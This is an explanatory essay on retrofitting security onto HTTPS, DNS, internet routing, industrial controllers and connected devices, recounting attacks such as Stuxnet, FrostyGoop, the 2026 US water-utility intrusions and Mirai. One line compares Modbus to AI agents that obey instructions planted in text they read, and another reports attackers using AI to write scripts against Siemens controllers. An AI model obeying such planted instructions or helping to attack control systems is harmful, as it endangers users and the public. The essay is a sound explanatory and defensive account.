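*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95% to 99% by about 2020, with little change since. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) puts HTTPS at 39% of page loads when Let's Encrypt began and at more than 95% today in many parts of the world. APNIC, which counts sites instead of visits, says that at least 88% of sites now use TLS.

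The share of page loads that use HTTPS can differ even between people who read the same pages. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine results, all on plain HTTP sites. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of the page loads use HTTPS. The other returns to Google with the back button and reloads it before each new result, so 50% do. Counts of page loads also give popular sites more weight. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018) found that most page visits used HTTPS only because a minority of popular sites supported it.

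This makes it harder to say how much of the rise was due to Let's Encrypt. By 2019 it had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined, but it ranked fourth by the number of secure connections that users of Firefox's test version made. The busiest sites were evidently still using other authorities, so free certificates probably mattered most to small sites.

Revelations about surveillance had also prompted large companies to encrypt, and Google's search engine gave HTTPS sites a slight advantage. The White House ordered federal agencies to adopt HTTPS. *Tracking the US government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017), by 18F, a technology office inside the US government, reports that after the order HTTPS went from a clear minority to a clear majority of executive-branch domains, and that the government overtook the private sector in adopting it.

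### Browser makers raise the pressure

Browser makers are gatekeepers for HTTPS, meaning they can change security for most users by changing their own products. They used this power gradually. In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an HTTP page. In 2018 Chrome began labelling all HTTP pages "Not Secure". By then site owners could remove the label by switching to HTTPS with a free certificate, which most could not get three years earlier.

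*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people overlook labels, and that labels appear only after the browser has made the unsafe connection. Many of the remaining HTTP connections last only a moment because the site immediately redirects the visitor to its HTTPS version, so the browser has no time to show a label. An attacker needs only one such connection to send the visitor somewhere else.

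In October 2026 Chrome therefore began asking permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. It does not ask again about sites the user visits regularly. Google had offered this as an option since 2022 and had tested it as the default for a small share of users, who typically saw fewer than one warning a week. Thompson and colleagues say that high adoption of HTTPS made a stronger measure possible. If Chrome had asked in 2015, it would have interrupted people on more than half of their visits, and many would have learned to click through the warnings.

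The new default does not cover private addresses, such as the one for a home router's settings page. Thousands of routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so no authority can certify that any one of them owns it. Attacks on these connections are harder because the attacker has to be on the same local network.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common type of digital signature, from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site with such a key in its certificate chain will then see a full-page warning. Google says only that the plan reflects its commitment to keeping users safe by default, and that "to reflect increased urgency" it is speeding up the web's move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

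Owners of affected sites have a little over three months to get a new certificate from an authority that doesn't use a P-256 key. Many will not have to do anything, because Let's Encrypt's own elliptic-curve keys are already longer, according to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026). Such a short deadline would have been hard to imagine when administrators replaced certificates by hand once a year. The deadline also means that a single company can impose work on site owners worldwide, who have little say in the date.

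### Signed domain names

Two other retrofits have gone more slowly. One protects the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Before a browser connects to example.com, it requests the site's numerical address from a server called a resolver, often run by the user's internet provider. In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false addresses in a resolver's memory. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the directory so that resolvers can detect forgeries. Engineers published it as a proposed standard in January 1997, "and then nothing happened", according to APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024).

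Adoption of DNSSEC is still low. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives 2025 rates of 36% for validation, in which resolvers check signatures, and 7% for secure delegation, which links a domain's signatures to those of the level above it. Protection requires both. In 2024, about a third of users had resolvers that checked signatures, but only 3.2% of queries to one large resolver were for signed names. APNIC multiplied the two figures and estimated that about 1% of lookups were checked. APNIC (2025) also reported that some internet providers have turned checking off.

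APNIC's explanation is economic. An owner who signs a domain depends on the operators of every level above it, such as .com, to sign theirs, and on other people's resolvers to check the result. All of them bear costs, and a mistake can make the domain unreachable. The benefit is hard to see, because the browser usually cannot tell whether a resolver checked anything. The browser therefore has to verify the site through TLS, after which a forged address matters much less.

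DANE, proposed in 2012, would have made DNSSEC more useful by letting site owners publish their keys in the directory instead of going to a certificate authority. APNIC thinks DANE might have succeeded in the mid-1990s, but by 2021 the certificate system was too entrenched to replace. Collingridge's problem evidently can affect security measures as well as the technologies they protect.

DNSSEC may yet be automated, as Let's Encrypt automated web certificates. The registries for several country domains, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se, already let a domain's operator update its signing information automatically. The operator of .com, which has 159.4 million domains, needs approval from ICANN, the body that oversees the naming system, before it can do the same. Engineers have published guidelines that could help win that approval.

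### Validated routes

The other slow retrofit protects the routes that data takes. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which announce to one another the blocks of addresses they can reach. If a network's operator announces a block that belongs to someone else, by mistake or on purpose, traffic meant for that block can be diverted to the operator's network. With the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of a block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record.

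APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that in early 2026, 60.3% of routes worldwide matched a signed record, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% conflicted with one. Hurricane Electric, a network company, later found records for 67.43% of announced blocks on 29 June, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). These figures measure only signing. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) notes that signing gives limited protection unless other networks check the records. The records also cover only where a route begins. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that only about 0.5% of networks have published a newer kind of record that helps others check the rest of the path.

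A country's share of signed routes can rise quickly. Indonesia's went from 66% to more than 90% in three months, and Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes a rise in China from 4% to 81% within months. Changes this fast suggest that a few large address holders, or someone able to coordinate them, can produce most of the increase. But *ru-RPKI-ready*, by Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, found that some important holders still face significant barriers.

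The incentives differ much as the results do. A site owner who turns on HTTPS protects that site's visitors the same day, because their browsers already support it. A network that rejects false routes also benefits at once, since its own customers are less likely to reach a hijacker's server, but the holder who signs a record depends on other networks to check it. The first owners to sign their domains gained very little because hardly any resolvers were checking signatures, while resolver operators had few signed names to check, and nobody had a browser maker's power to make both groups act.

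HTTPS still depends on these weaker systems. When Let's Encrypt tests whether someone controls a site, it looks up the site's address in the DNS and sends its request over ordinary internet routes. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who hijacks the route can answer the test in the owner's place and obtain a genuine certificate for the owner's site.

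## Connecting industrial control systems

Browser makers could get most of the web to use encryption because browsers update themselves every few weeks. The controllers in a waterworks may run the same software for 10 to 20 years, and their owners dislike interrupting them. Industrial controllers also operate physical equipment, so a stranger who can send them commands can flood a street or cut off a district's heating.

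A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that controls machinery. It reads its sensors, runs a program that an engineer has loaded, sets its outputs and repeats the cycle, usually many times a second. At a water tower, for example, a PLC might start a pump when the water level falls below a minimum. Operators watch and adjust the process on a screen, and a company with many sites can supervise them all from one control room. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) in offices.

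### Commands without a sender

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) dates Modbus, a protocol for sending commands to controllers, to 1979, and DNP3, which many power and water companies use, to 1993. Many plants still depend on both. A basic Modbus command has four parts: the address of the receiving device, a code for the action (such as reading or changing a value), the data, and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. No field identifies the sender, and a controller that receives a properly formed command to change a setting will carry it out. The checksum is meant to catch errors caused by electrical noise, and anyone who can write a false command can also calculate its checksum.

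Modbus is therefore insecure by design, like ActiveX. AI agents have a similar weakness when they obey instructions planted in text they read. But the design of Modbus was sensible in 1979, when it ran over a cable between a few machines. Only one of them could issue commands, so engineers had no reason to identify the sender. An intruder would have had to enter the building and tap the cable.

However, isolation was never complete. In 2000, a disgruntled former employee in Queensland, Australia, took control of the local sewage system using a laptop, a radio transmitter and knowledge of the system. According to *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, this released a million litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers. The paper argues that the industry misread the incident and then stayed complacent for years while companies connected more of their equipment.

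### "Convergence"

Manufacturers increasingly built control systems from ordinary office technology, such as Windows computers and Ethernet cabling, because it was cheap and familiar. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) explains that these off-the-shelf products made it possible to connect business networks to control systems. Modbus commands, which still did not identify their sender, could now travel over networks that many other machines could reach.

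Owners had good reasons to connect their control systems. Managers could see a plant's output without sending someone to read the gauges, a manufacturer could diagnose a fault from another country, and one operator could look after a dozen pumping stations. Duque Anton, Fraunholz and colleagues (2021), in *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems*, accept that opening these networks made plants easier to administer. They also describe how the danger grew. At first an intruder had to break into the office network and move from there to the machinery, but later owners connected many devices directly to the internet.

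Consultants called the trend IT/OT convergence. In March 2011, for instance, the research firm Gartner announced that IT and operational technology were converging. The word suggests two things drifting together on their own, and the leaders of AOL and Time Warner had used it to similar effect a decade earlier. Somebody at each company had to order the connection, so *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues, 2021) gives a better description when it says that industrial organisations "aggressively move towards" integrating IT.

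Gartner's forecast contains only the premise that the technology would be adopted. Gartner urged IT managers to take part but did not tell engineers to leave security until later. When the US Congress made a more digital grid national policy in the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, it included "full cyber-security" among the aims. People treated connection as the way industry was going, but there is little sign that they openly argued for connecting systems first and securing them afterwards. Officials in the American smart-grid programme did roughly that without arguing for it.

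### The smart-grid grants

In February 2009, Congress passed the Recovery Act to stimulate the economy during a severe recession. The act gave the Energy Department's electricity office about $4.5 billion. That was nearly 33 times the office's regular appropriation for the year, according to the department's inspector general in *The Department of Energy's $700 Million Smart Grid Demonstration Program* (2013). Agencies generally had until 30 September 2010 to commit Recovery Act money.

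The office awarded 99 recipients $3.5 billion in Smart Grid Investment Grants, which paid up to half the cost of modernising parts of the grid. Each applicant had to describe its approach to security, and the department's reviewers found that 36 of the 99 descriptions lacked at least one required element. The department made the awards anyway and told recipients to write fuller plans.

*The Department's Management of the Smart Grid Investment Grant Program* (2012), an audit by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, examined five of those plans and found that three were incomplete. Officials had approved the plans despite knowing about many of the weaknesses. One recipient indicated in its plan that it had a process for assessing risks, but told the auditors that it had never carried out a formal assessment. Recipients had the three-year grant period to put their security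 controls in place, and the auditors warned that attackers could get in before the controls were ready.

Here the administrative schedule was based on the premise that problems could be repaired later. The auditors partly blamed an "accelerated planning, development, and deployment approach". The department had been so intent on paying out the money quickly that it had not trained enough people to supervise the grants. All ten project officers were supervising projects well above $10 million, but only two were trained and certified under the department's own rules, and one of those two was certified only for grants below $10 million.

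The department had a reasonable defence. No federal or state rules then required security measures on distribution networks, the lower-voltage lines that supply homes, so asking for a plan at all was an extra precaution. A corporate officer had to sign each plan, and experts reviewed progress at annual site visits, after which many recipients strengthened their plans. Officials also denied that their guidance had required detailed descriptions of risks and controls. The auditors agreed that it had not required detailed descriptions of controls, but replied that the grant terms had asked for detailed descriptions of how recipients assessed and reduced risks.

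The auditors also thought that the absence of rules made the grants a "unique opportunity" to promote good security. This is the stronger argument, because the department could refuse to pay a company that hadn't finished its plan, but lost much of that leverage once it made the award. Waiting would have delayed the spending, though, and Congress wanted the money spent while people were out of work. The government's first smart-grid security guidelines did not appear until August 2010, only weeks before the deadline for committing the money.

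The hurry therefore came from a stimulus law, not from a claim that the smart grid was inevitable. The audit is evidence of poor planning but not of harm. The auditors read only five plans and did not report that anyone had broken into a system the grants paid for.

### Attacks from 2010 to 2025

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant had no internet connection. It spread between Windows computers, partly on USB drives, until it reached the ones that engineers used to program Siemens controllers. It then altered the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Experts widely attribute the attack to the United States and Israel.

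The attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply came through office networks. In December 2015 intruders broke into the business networks of three distribution companies, stole passwords and used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. A year later, malicious software at a substation near Kyiv sent commands directly in the protocols that grid equipment uses, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. Ukrainian engineers restored power quickly because they could still go to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

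In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with software now known as Triton. Safety controllers work separately from the ordinary ones and shut a process down when it becomes dangerous, so if they are disabled, a later fault can cause an explosion. The attackers made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down before anyone was hurt. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked the reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

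FrostyGoop is the attack that depended most directly on the design of Modbus. In January 2024, in freezing weather, attackers sent Modbus commands to heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine, causing the controllers to work from false measurements. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for almost two days.

In December 2025 attackers struck about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million people. They damaged equipment at the farms, and grid operators lost remote contact with the sites, but the farms kept producing electricity and homes stayed warm. The security firm Dragos called it the first major cyberattack on distributed energy, meaning power from many small sites instead of a few large stations. Small sites depend heavily on remote control because keeping staff at each one would cost too much.

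### The attacks of 2026

Many of the attacks in 2026 required less skill. From 27 July, water companies in at least seven American states reported that intruders had reached their controllers over the internet, changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords. Some lost pressure or had flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) added that the attacks led to boil-water notices and forced operators to run equipment by hand for sustained periods.

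CISA later confirmed that attackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in at least 12 states in July alone, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The agency also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That may be true nationally, but households that had to boil their water could reasonably consider the disruption significant.

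CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) reports that officials suspected hackers backed by Iran. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an earlier advisory from US agencies on similar attacks, blamed a group affiliated with Iran for disruption and financial loss at a few sites. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that one such group had spent 18 months building tools to tamper with several makers' controllers. The group didn't need an undiscovered software flaw to get in because, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the controllers were "simply reachable from the internet".

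AI has made such attacks easier. US agencies warned in August that attackers were using it to write scripts to attack Siemens controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). Dana Simberkoff, a security executive, told SecureWorld that "the vulnerabilities were already there".

Other countries and industries also had incidents. A small British power plant reportedly shut down for four days in July after an attack attributed to Iranian hackers (Woollacott, 2026, *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant*). An attack reported in October disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets (Bosch, 2026, *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers*). The annual survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that a third of industrial organisations had had an incident, and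 recorded the largest one-year jump so far (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). Companies noticing more intrusions could explain some of that rise, but the water attacks suggest that much of it is real.

Even if remote monitoring was bound to come, these water companies and their contractors still chose how to provide it. Convergence did not require them to leave a controller open to the whole internet. Among the systems targeted in July, the most common arrangement was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. An operator can get the same remote access through a gateway, a computer that checks who is connecting before it passes anything on.

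### OT:ICEFALL

According to *OT:ICEFALL*, a report by the security company Forescout, a research project called Project Basecamp had examined industrial controllers ten years earlier and coined the phrase "insecure by design" for what it found. Forescout repeated the exercise on a larger scale and found 56 weaknesses in products from several manufacturers. CISA (2022) announced these weaknesses and sorted them into four groups: insecure protocols for engineering work, weak cryptography or broken login checks, insecure updates, and built-in functions that let an intruder run programs.

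Only nine of the 56 vulnerabilities came from protocols with no authentication, meaning no check on who is sending a command, according to Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments*. In many other cases the manufacturer had added a check but done it badly, so these were not insecure by design in the strict sense. Forescout later raised the total to 61.

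*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) covers 53 of the weaknesses. The researchers took 45 product families from ten manufacturers, recorded the messages each device exchanged and reverse-engineered its software to learn what the messages meant. They then looked for checks on dangerous operations, such as stopping a controller or replacing its program. Every product had at least one trivial weakness.

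Their figures on updates are the most worrying, because an attacker who can replace a device's firmware, its built-in software, controls the device completely. Only 51% of the devices required any login for an update, and 78% had no digital signature to show that an update came from the manufacturer. None of the systems examined signed the control programs that engineers load. Only 17% of the devices had a physical switch with separate positions for running and programming. Staff at the Saudi plant had left a switch of this kind in the programming position.

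Manufacturers disputed some of the findings. Wetzels and colleagues changed their minds in fewer than five cases and published 10 to 15 findings over a manufacturer's objection. Some manufacturers did not count an insecure option as a vulnerability if it was kept for compatibility with older equipment. Others preferred to say nothing until they had a patch, because an announcement helps attackers. That concern is fair when a patch is days away, but the researchers reply that the weakness exists whether or not anyone announces it, and an owner who doesn't know about it cannot put a firewall in front of the device.

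Forescout sells products that monitor industrial networks, and the researchers picked equipment common among its customers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. But large companies and public bodies were using the sampled products, and the researchers confirmed their findings by experiment or with the manufacturer.

### Adding authentication

Engineers have written secure versions of both old protocols, DNP3 and Modbus. With DNP3 Secure Authentication, a device that receives an important command sends back a random number. The control room combines that number with a secret key that both sides hold and returns the result. The device does the same calculation and carries out the command only if the results match. An intruder without the key cannot produce the right result, and resending an old one fails because the number changes each time. The secure version of Modbus,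 published in 2018, sends Modbus commands through TLS, the protocol that protects HTTPS, and requires both sides to present certificates.

Either method would have made the FrostyGoop commands much harder to send, but neither would have stopped the intruders in Ukraine in 2015. They were using the companies' own control software, so their commands would have come from a machine with the right key.

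Reliable adoption figures for the secure versions are hard to find. The incentives resemble those for signed domain names, because a controller that can check commands is no safer until the control room can prove its identity. Unlike a website, a pumping station can't get a certificate from Let's Encrypt in a few seconds. Someone has to give every device a key, replace the key when it expires, and make sure an expired key never stops an operator from closing a valve. During the changeover, a company with both old and new equipment may have to keep accepting unauthenticated commands.

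All of this is slow because the equipment stays in use for so long. If a company keeps controllers for 20 years and replaces 5% of them each year, half of today's controllers would still be running in ten years, even if every new one were secure. If it kept them for ten years, half would still be running in five. Microsoft could send a firewall to computers that people already owned, but Forescout expected many of the OT:ICEFALL weaknesses to stay unpatched for a long time because they affect the devices' core functions, according to Industrial Cyber.

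### Certificates and firewalls

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for industrial security. It grades products from level 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to level 4 (protection against attackers with a government's resources). Buyers can use it to demand security without becoming security experts.

Certification has not guaranteed much so far. Wetzels and colleagues found that 74% of the products they examined had a security certificate, either under IEC 62443 or another scheme. They blame the weakness of certification on vague definitions, such as attackers with "moderate resources", and narrow tests. An assessor may confirm that a product has a login screen without discovering that the controller accepts commands from any program that skips the screen. The researchers found faults that the standards do cover, so it is not a full defence for manufacturers to say that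 a level 1 certificate never promised protection against a deliberate attack. Some manufacturers also advertised products as designed to level 3 or 4 without having them certified at all.

Segmentation is the most promising option for old equipment because it doesn't require changing the equipment. The owner divides the network into zones and puts a firewall or gateway between them, so that a controller receives commands only from the few machines that need to send them. This applies the principle of least privilege to a network. The FBI and EPA recommended segmentation to water companies in July 2026, along with strong passwords and turning physical switches to the position that blocks changes. An owner can do most of this much faster than replacing a plant's controllers.

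It fails when someone opens another way in. CISA warned that even companies with mature security should check for undocumented cellular modems installed by a supplier or contractor. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside firms had set up similar networks for several victims, so one contractor's usual setup could expose many towns.

The cost depends on where a company starts. Christopher Hills, a security strategist, told SecureWorld that getting rid of default passwords takes discipline, not new investment. That is true of passwords, but somebody has to install and maintain a gateway, and another expert in the same article said that water utilities "don't have the right resources". When utilities go without a gateway, residents bear much of the harm and also pay for the repair through their bills or taxes.

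### Mandatory rules for the grid

In the United States, regulation of control system security has gone furthest in electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body with legal powers, writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (NERC CIP) standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the first set in 2008. Companies must identify their important systems, control access to them, train staff and report incidents, or face fines. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against one company for 127 violations.

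The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General summarised the rules' early weaknesses in its smart-grid audit. The rules left out some commonly recommended controls, and the timetable for introducing them was too slow for the risk. The commission could approve NERC's proposals, send them back or order changes, but it could not write its own standards when a new threat appeared. The rules cover only the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and high-voltage lines. They exclude most local distribution, including much of the equipment that the smart-grid grants paid for.

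The number of attacks NERC CIP has prevented is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same grid without it. But it has given every large power company a reason to pay for security, however its managers judge the risk. American water companies have no comparable national rules. The EPA tried in 2023 to add cybersecurity to state inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan after several states and two water associations sued. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that the 2026 attacks have increased support for minimum standards and for money to help utilities meet them.

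### Availability and safety first

Operators have a serious objection to many of these measures. An office can restart its computers overnight, but a water plant or a furnace may have to run for months without stopping. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* notes that plants do not routinely install patches because patching can interrupt the process. A login check can also lock out an operator who has forgotten a password and has only seconds to stop a machine. Engineers have good reason to put safety and availability ahead of secrecy, because an outage they cause themselves can harm people as much as one caused by a hacker.

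The record partly supports them. The worst of the blackouts lasted hours, and operators repeatedly limited the damage by switching to manual control, which the FBI and EPA now advise every water company to practise. Companies lose that protection if they save money by removing hand controls or cutting the staff who know how to use them.

But the objection applies mainly to changes inside the controller. A gateway at the edge of the network does not slow an operator standing beside the pump, and engineers can install it during planned maintenance. Availability also suffers when security is missing. In July 2026 the intruders locked operators out of their controllers by setting passwords on them.

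## Connected consumer devices

A water company employs someone to look after its controllers, but in most homes nobody looks after the doorbell camera or the baby monitor. These devices belong to the "internet of things", the usual name for everyday objects that send and receive data over the internet. Its promoters were forecasting its size long before most households owned such a device.

### Fifty billion devices

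The best-known forecast came from Ericsson, a Swedish maker of mobile network equipment. In February 2010 its chief executive, Hans Vestberg, urged telecom companies to seize the opportunity for growth as the world connected 50 billion devices (Ericsson, *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband*, 2010). A month later he told Fortune (2010) that this would happen by 2020 and that the devices would include machines from pacemakers to cash registers. He repeated the vision to investors in April (Ericsson, *CEO to shareholders*, 2010).

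The number spread quickly. 3G4G Blog's *50 Billion Connected Devices by 2020 (2025?)* (2010) reported that everyone at an industry conference that May was quoting it, although some speakers had moved the date to 2025 or 2030. In September, Mats Alendal, a marketing director at Ericsson, presented it to network operators in South Africa. In ITWeb's *50bn connected devices by 2020* (2010), the reporter wrote that operators had to prepare for "this inevitable reality". Alendal himself said that "anything that benefits from a network connection will have one". By February 2011, Ericsson thought there might be more than 50 billion connected devices, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson Raises Target* (2011).

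Cisco, which also sells network equipment, published the same figure two months later. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, started from an estimate of 500 million connected devices in 2003 and a finding by researchers in China that the internet was doubling in size every 5.32 years. At that rate, there would have been only about 4.6 billion devices by 2020. The forecast makes sense only if it starts from the 12.5 billion devices that Evans counted in 2010, after the rapid growth of smartphones and tablets. The same rate then gives about 46 billion by 2020.

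The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that about 21.7 billion devices were connected in 2020, or 11.7 billion without phones and computers. Evans had included phones, so the larger number is the fair comparison, and it is less than half of what he predicted. In 2015, Ericsson cut its own forecast for 2020 to 26 billion. People did connect a great many devices, as the promoters predicted, but far more slowly.

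Evans named three large barriers to growth: the shortage of internet addresses, power for sensors, and a lack of agreed standards, including standards for security. He assured readers that "these issues will get worked out. It is only a matter of time." This links the premise that the technology will be adopted to the premise that its problems will be fixed, more openly than anything in Gates's 1995 memo. Evans expected the benefits of connected devices to lead to the fixes, and did not discuss who would pay for them. But he did not advise anyone to ship insecure products, and Cisco (2013) later warned that growth could suffer unless companies combined security technology with policies to protect privacy.

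### The FTC's advice in 2015

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, held a workshop on connected devices in November 2013 and published their conclusions in *Privacy & Security in a Connected World* (2015). The report opens with Cisco's forecast of 50 billion devices, which the staff attributed to "experts".

Their security advice was sound. Companies should build protection in from the start, assess the risks, test products before selling them and, where feasible, patch known flaws for as long as a product is in use. If a device had a default password at all, the buyer should have to change it during set-up. Marc Rogers of the security firm Lookout had told the workshop that default passwords should never reach production. He said manufacturers either saw the necessary checks as a hindrance or claimed that security was the customer's responsibility.

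The staff also foresaw most of what went wrong the next year. They warned that attackers could take over large numbers of insecure devices and use them against other people's systems. They also warned that makers of cheap devices might have no economic reason to provide updates, and that buyers might never hear about updates that did exist. They cited one case in which about 40,000 of the 46,000 buyers of a connected camera had not installed the fix for a known flaw.

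Even so, the staff concluded that a law specific to connected devices would be "premature", because the industry was young and had great potential for innovation. In its announcement, the FTC gave the technology's rapid evolution as the reason. Several participants had argued for restraint. The Mercatus Center, which published Thierer's case for permissionless innovation, asked policymakers not to regulate "before serious harms are demonstrated". Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who was by then working at Google, expected that people would have to experience problems before they understood them.

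This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it applies better to privacy, which Cerf was discussing, than to passwords. In 2013 nobody could say what a health insurer might one day infer from a fitness tracker, but security engineers already knew that shared passwords were dangerous.

The staff did ask Congress for a general data security law that would protect the working of devices as well as personal information, since someone who tampers with a pacemaker can injure its wearer without stealing any data. A general law also doesn't go out of date with each new gadget. Congress did not pass one. FTC staff later repeated the "premature" view to another US agency, according to Next TV's *FTC*. When the attacks came in 2016, no federal law specifically prohibited a manufacturer from giving every camera the same password.

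### Mirai

Mirai was a program that took over connected devices and joined them into a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls remotely. The fullest account is *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Antonakakis, April and colleagues. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for seven months, recognised infected devices by a quirk in the messages those devices sent, and collected more than 1,000 copies of the program.

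A device infected with Mirai contacted random addresses, looking mainly for Telnet, an old remote login service. When it found a machine running Telnet, it tried ten combinations of username and password, chosen at random from a list of 62. The list contained factory settings, such as the password "123456" for one company's cameras and "888888" for another's video recorders. If a combination worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai on the new machine. Mirai then shut down the machine's login service, which kept out rival botnets.

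Restarting a device removed the Mirai infection but didn't change the password, so the device could be infected again. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), journalist Brian Krebs's website, estimated that Mirai would take over an ordinary camera on its factory settings about three minutes after it went online.

The Mirai outbreak began on 1 August 2016 and reached about 65,000 devices in 20 hours. The botnet held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices during September. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after attackers added a way to exploit a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. KrebsOnSecurity puts the September figure at 600,000, but Antonakakis and colleagues' hourly counts show at most half that many. Attackers therefore needed only factory passwords for the most famous attacks, but they also needed a software flaw to reach the peak.

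After Code Red, Microsoft learned to turn off services that most people never use. Fifteen years later, makers of cameras and recorders were shipping devices with Telnet switched on and passwords that anyone could look up. Antonakakis and colleagues describe this as a reversal of two decades of progress.

The operators used Mirai for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send traffic to a target until it slows down or fails. Schneier on Security's *Lessons From the Dyn DDoS Attack* explains that the attacker wins by sending more data than the defender can process. On 21 September, an attack on Krebs's website reached 623 gigabits a second, 35 times the average of the earlier attacks on it. Akamai had been protecting the site for free but had to drop it because the traffic was affecting paying customers.

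On 21 October attackers struck Dyn, a company that answered requests for the addresses of other companies' websites. People had trouble reaching Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter, although nobody had attacked those sites. Dyn gave Antonakakis and colleagues about 107,000 IP addresses that had taken part in the attack. Of these, 71% matched devices the researchers had seen spreading Mirai, so other machines may have been involved too. Many of the attack commands also targeted PlayStation's servers. The researchers think the attacker was probably after gaming services and disrupted the rest of Dyn's customers by accident.

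### Who bore the damage

Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what the attack on Krebs cost the owners of the devices, according to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018). They measured how much extra electricity and data infected devices used in a laboratory. A video recorder used less than 1% more power. A camera used about 13% more and sent a little over 6 megabytes in half an hour. Using their cost model, they estimated a total of $323,973.75 for the 24,000 devices thought to have attacked Krebs, or about $13.50 each.

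Even $13.50 is probably an overestimate. Most of it was the estimated price of extra data, and Krebs pointed out that most people with fast home connections would never see such a charge. The researchers agreed that it might not appear on a bill, but argued that internet providers would eventually pass the cost on to customers. Whatever the exact total, an owner who lost a few dollars without noticing had little reason to spend an evening learning how to change a camera's password, or to pay more for a better camera.

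By contrast, Akamai estimated that continuing to defend the site would have cost millions of dollars, while the attacker had rented the devices for a few hundred. Neither the devices' owners nor the manufacturers, who had already been paid, bore the cost of the damage. The damage also crossed borders. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had about 41% of the infected devices in September 2016, while half of Mirai's victims were in the United States.

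Buyers could not easily have punished careless manufacturers, because a camera with a shared password looks the same in the shop as one without. Suing was not promising either. JD Supra, a legal news site, noted that an early American case with similar product liability claims, brought by car buyers against Toyota, "did not fare well".

### Repairs that reached the device

Manufacturers can fix devices after selling them, as they have with cars and pacemakers. In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep from miles away while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a motorway. They used the mobile phone network to break into its entertainment system. Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

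Fiat Chrysler mailed owners a USB stick with new software, which they could install themselves or take to a dealer. Some security specialists disliked this method because criminals could mail USB sticks with malicious software. Sprint, the mobile network, also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected even owners who never installed the update. American law requires carmakers to repair safety defects free of charge, so Fiat Chrysler paid for the software and the postage.

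The pacemakers were harder to repair. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new firmware for about 465,000 US pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had recently bought. Without the update, someone nearby with the right radio equipment could have changed a pacemaker's settings or run down its battery. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient.

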